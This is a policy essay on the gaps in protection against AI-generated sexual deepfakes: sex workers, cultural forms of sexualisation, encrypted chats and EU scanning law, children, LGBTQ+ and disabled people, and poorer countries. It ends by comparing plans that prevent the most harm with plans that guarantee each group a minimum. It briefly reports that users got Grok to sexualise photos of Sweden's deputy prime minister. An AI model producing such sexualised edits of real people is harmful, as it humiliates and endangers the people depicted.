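A performer can be a victim when someone alters pictures of her or puts another woman's face on her body. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind* argues that lawmakers who think only of the person whose face appears forget the performer whose body is used. The argument fits face swaps best, since a nudification service may generate a body that isn't any real person's.

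Fortune (2024) describes the case of Carolina Samani, a creator in Miami. An Instagram account under the name Julia Rossi used her pictures, with a different face, to sell pornography. Samani reported the account several times, but it stayed up for many months and disappeared only while Fortune was investigating. Rules on intimate images fit her case badly because they protect identifiable people, and her face had been replaced.

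Copyright should fit better, since a performer who films herself usually owns the footage. But a copyright notice requires a full name and address, which a woman who works under a stage name has good reason to withhold. A lawyer told Fortune that the altered version might also count as a new, "transformative" work, although she thought creators could still have a strong claim.

AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* found that most platforms ask for identifying information before they take an image down. Laura, a British sex worker, found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity. The police told her they could do little because it was AI-generated. Kelly, a refugee in Turkey who had done sex work, received fake nudes from an acquaintance who threatened to report them to the authorities. All the sex workers interviewed had lost income because they had become afraid to advertise. The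 article is better evidence of how these barriers work than of how common they are, because the reporter interviewed few people and also works for a sex workers' rights organisation.

Helplines or performers' organisations could close part of this gap by checking a performer's identity and reporting on her behalf, so that the platform never learns her name. They would need paid staff and a way to stop rivals from using the channel against one another. Platforms could also store perceptual fingerprints of the performer's own catalogue. A face swap leaves most of a picture unchanged, so the altered picture's fingerprint might still match the original's. Such loose matching requires human reviewers, because it could otherwise remove the lawful pictures she earns her living from.

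### People sexualized without nudity

An image can humiliate someone without showing any intimate parts. AlgorithmWatch describes a fake photograph of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, on a bed in a chemise. Users of X also had Grok alter photos of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, to exaggerate her body and put her in a sexualized pose. The EU's new ban would not cover the Meloni picture, because it applies only to images showing intimate parts or sexual activity.

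A flat rule against making a real person's clothing more revealing would block many such edits, including those that users make gradually through Grok, but it would also block some harmless ones.

Other images count as intimate only in the victim's culture. If someone edits a photograph to remove the headscarf that a woman always wears in public, her family may see it as a nude picture, while a moderator elsewhere sees an ordinary portrait. The questions in the main prevalence surveys were about nude or sexual images, so she would probably answer no to all of them, and the surveys can't show how many women this happens to.

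No filter can know what a stranger normally wears, so closing this gap requires a wider definition of an intimate image that applies when the victim reports it. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 already counts an image as intimate if it shows someone without the religious or cultural attire they consistently wear in public. Moderators would have to take the victim's word about what she usually wears, and some people would make false claims. Platforms could limit that risk by applying the wider definition only to altered images.

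### Private chats and the dispute over scanning

Boys and girls who use Report Remove often say that their images are already circulating on messaging apps, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Analysis of Report Remove*. Once an image is in a private chat, the app's company learns of it only if someone in the chat reports it or the company scans messages. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, so that only the sender and recipient can read the messages, the company can't scan its servers for the image.

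The European Union's dispute over scanning private messages concerns only the sexual abuse of children. EU privacy law restricts companies from examining private messages, but a temporary exemption let them look voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. In March 2026 the Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, and the exemption lapsed in April. In July the proposal returned under a procedure in which rejecting it took 360 votes, an absolute majority of all members. It passed because only 314 members voted to reject it, while 276 voted against rejection, according to *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the exemption.

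The restored exemption runs until April 3, 2028, and leaves out end-to-end encrypted chats. Negotiators working on a permanent law have provisionally left these chats out too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagree about whether companies may look for new images as well as known ones, and whether a judge should have to approve specific targets. The next round of talks is on December 8.

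Supporters of scanning cite the fall in reports when it stopped. The Internet Watch Foundation's *EU Failure on Child Safety* says that reports of child abuse from EU accounts fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks in late 2020, when companies were unsure whether scanning was legal. The drop shows that scanning had been producing many of the reports, but not how many children they helped. The foundation also notes that a law restricted to known images would miss newly generated ones. For encrypted apps, it proposes checking messages before they are encrypted and sent, which it compares to scanning for malware.

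EDRi objects that companies would be searching everyone's messages, though almost no one is suspected of anything. It wants scanning limited to specific suspects. That position won 322 votes to 255 in July but also fell short of 360. Checking pictures before encryption doesn't meet this objection, because the phone still inspects every picture for a purpose its owner didn't choose. Victims also need private conversations, for example to ask a friend for help.

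Both sides of the debate over scanning private messages have a serious case where children are concerned, but the case for scanning is much weaker for adults. Any sexual image of a child is abuse, whereas an adult may have chosen to send a nude picture to a partner, and software can't tell whether they consented. Suppose adults send a million nude pictures in private messages, of which 1,000 are synthetic and made without consent. A detector that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would find 900 abusive pictures and flag 9,990 others. Reviewers would open about 11 couples' private pictures for every abusive one, so scanning would expose intimate images to strangers, which is the harm it is meant to prevent.

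Matching only the fingerprints that victims have submitted avoids most of these false alarms, and it is easiest to start with services that don't use end-to-end encryption. In the EU, such matching would need its own legal basis, because the exemption covers only the abuse of children.

For encrypted chats, the better option is a button that lets any member report a single message to the company, which reads nothing else. This takes moderators' time and depends on a recipient who is willing to object, which the interviews with perpetrators suggest is uncommon. Some victims would therefore remain unprotected, which is a reason to put more effort into stopping these images from being made.

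### People who never find out

One perpetrator interviewed by Flynn and colleagues said of the woman in his pictures that "we didn't really assume that it was going to come back to her". That assumption may often be correct. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 public models that reproduce people's likenesses, downloaded nearly 15 million times. It also warns that many users may keep their models at home or share them privately.

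Once an image exists, a victim who doesn't know about it depends on others to act, such as a search engine that clears records from seized sites or police who tell the people depicted in files they find. Telling victims takes officers' time and can cause distress. A woman who learns that a colleague made images of her three years ago may get the chance to have them deleted but lose her peace of mind. Police should probably still tell victims by default, with a counsellor available, because a victim who doesn't know can't protect herself if copies surface.

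Automatic face searches of the web could find more victims, but anyone who can search for a woman's face could also use the tool to stalk her. The loss of privacy is too great unless she has asked for the search.

### Children targeted by classmates

Finkelhor, Colburn and colleagues (2026), in *Youth-Produced Images Are the Majority of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, asked Americans aged 18 to 28 about image abuse before they turned 18. The 3,254 episodes include pictures made by photo editing, but the researchers did not count AI images separately. Another young person was responsible in 30 percent of the episodes, an adult in 29 percent and someone of unknown age or identity in most of the rest. Young people were responsible in 46 percent of the episodes where someone else had taken an image without consent. In episodes involving threats, 54.5 percent had unknown perpetrators.

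The researchers recruited people who were likely to have had such experiences, so these figures are shares of episodes, not of children. They still suggest that a service built around anonymous blackmailers will help people facing threats more than it helps a girl whose classmates have altered her picture.

Report Remove may not be reaching enough girls. Boys use it most, while the images that Internet Watch Foundation analysts find elsewhere show far more girls. Children reported suspected fake images to the service 420 times in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 times in all of 2025, according to the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Children have been able to mark an image as fake only since 2025, so part of the rise may come from growing use of that option.

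Schools would reach more of these girls if each had a trained member of staff to sit with a pupil while she files a report and to get copies deleted the same day. In a country with 4,000 secondary schools, training one teacher in each for a day every year, at £200 per teacher, would cost £800,000 a year.

### LGBTQ+ and disabled people

In Henry's analysis, LGBTQ+ people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have received threats. They also report more image-based sexual abuse in general. Someone who is not out may face the further threat that the picture will reveal their sexuality. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data* cites findings that sexual minorities are also less likely to seek formal help.

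AlgorithmWatch describes Annie, a non-binary sex worker in Poland. Annie's former girlfriend sent nudified pictures to Annie's family and exposed Annie's sex work. The images spread, the backgrounds revealed Annie's address, and Annie had to move.

Reporting forms that don't involve the police or relatives would help at little cost. In schools, they conflict with the ordinary duty to tell parents, but a call home about a fake picture of two boys may reveal a pupil's sexuality before he has told anyone. Schools should let the pupil help decide what to tell his parents, even though some parents will object.

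There is much less evidence on disabled people. Lazard and colleagues include disability, race, sexuality and class among the subjects that research on deepfake abuse needs to cover. Some barriers are predictable even without a prevalence figure. A blind woman may be unable to check whether the person in a picture is her, and someone who relies on a carer to use a computer can't easily report that carer. Platforms could make forms work with screen readers, offer a simple-language version and accept reports by phone. Redesigning a form is mostly a one-off cost, and it would make reporting easier for everyone else too.

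### Countries and languages with little support

Most of the evidence behind these safeguards comes from rich countries. The ten-country survey included none in Africa. *Technology-facilitated gender-based violence against women and girls in sub-Saharan Africa* found four studies of extortion using intimate images or private conversations. In Tanzania, some perpetrators were university staff who coerced female students into sexual relationships. In Nigeria, blackmailers demanded money or sex. The review doesn't report how many cases involved AI images, but the same threats would work with a fake image.

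A removal deadline in American or British law does little for a woman in Malawi. A company that obeys the deadline may not offer her the same service. X's dedicated form, for example, is for people in the United States. Language is another barrier. A filter that detects abusive requests in English may miss them in Swahili, and a moderator who can't read the caption may not see that a picture is abusive.

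The cheapest remedy is for platforms to give everyone the form and the 48-hour limit they already give Americans. The software exists, so they would mainly pay for more moderators and translation. Fingerprints need no translation, and filters that compare a finished picture with the original photograph depend much less on language than word filters do. The woman in Malawi would still have no court to hear her case unless her own legislature provided one.

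### Most harm prevented or a minimum for every group

Some of these gaps, such as a badly designed form, cost so little to close that planners need not choose between groups. They face a hard choice with the large safeguards. We can show this in the worked example by dividing the 1,000 people by how their images were made and where the images went.

| Safeguard | Assistants (150 people) | Services, image on a cooperating platform (120) | Services, image elsewhere (480) | Open-weight models (250) | Total points |
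|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in assistants | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 270 |
| Removal without a report | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 230 |
| Action against services | 0 | 15% | 15% | 0 | 180 |
| Law | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 120 |
| Removal on report | 13% | 13% | 0 | 0 | 89 |

The percentages are the share of each group's harm that the safeguard prevents. A planner who can put only two safeguards in place and wants to prevent the most harm would choose refusal and action against services, for a total of 450 points. Neither would protect the 250 people depicted with open-weight models.

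If the planner requires that at least 5 percent of each group's harm be prevented, the law moves from fourth place to first because it is the only safeguard that meets that minimum for the open-weight group.

| Order of choice | Highest total | Running total | With a 5% minimum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | 270 | Law | 120 |
| 2 | Action against services | 450 | Refusal | 377 |
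| 3 | Removal without a report | 578 | Action against services | 548 |
| 4 | Law | 669 | Removal without a report | 669 |

With two safeguards, the minimum reduces the benefit by about 73 points, or 16 percent. With three, it reduces the benefit by 5 percent, and with four there is no reduction because both plans contain the same measures.

People who prefer the plan with the highest total can fairly object that guaranteeing each group a minimum of protection leaves other people unprotected. The 73-point difference represents 24 to 37 people whom the highest-total plan would have spared, and they matter as much as the people the law protects instead. If a group suffers more, its severity weight should already reflect that.

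Supporters of a minimum can reply that victims don't choose which tool somebody uses on them. The data are also likely to be worst for the people a plan leaves out, since surveys can't count women who don't know about their images, or women whose images the survey question doesn't cover. A total based on such data will undervalue protecting them. In this example, refusal alone could be worth anywhere from 135 to 365 points. That range is much wider than the 73 points a planner would save by rejecting a minimum, so the estimates aren't precise enough to support that choice.

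The minimum should apply, however, only to groups whose members share a reason for being unprotected, as in the coverage table. Otherwise, anyone could define a group so narrowly that no plan meets the minimum for it. The planner also has to check that a plan actually meets the minimum. The 5 percent for the open-weight group assumes that the law deters anonymous, skilled users as much as anyone else, but the evidence on perpetrators suggests that it deters them less. If it deters only 1 percent of them, none of the five safeguards meets the minimum.

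The planner would then have to look outside the list, for instance at rules requiring model-sharing sites to check add-ons for real people's likenesses before publishing them. If such rules prevented 10 percent of the open-weight cases, their total score would be 75 points, less than anything in the table, but a planner with a minimum would adopt them first. The sites would pay for the checks, and some users would lose add-ons of people who had consented to them.
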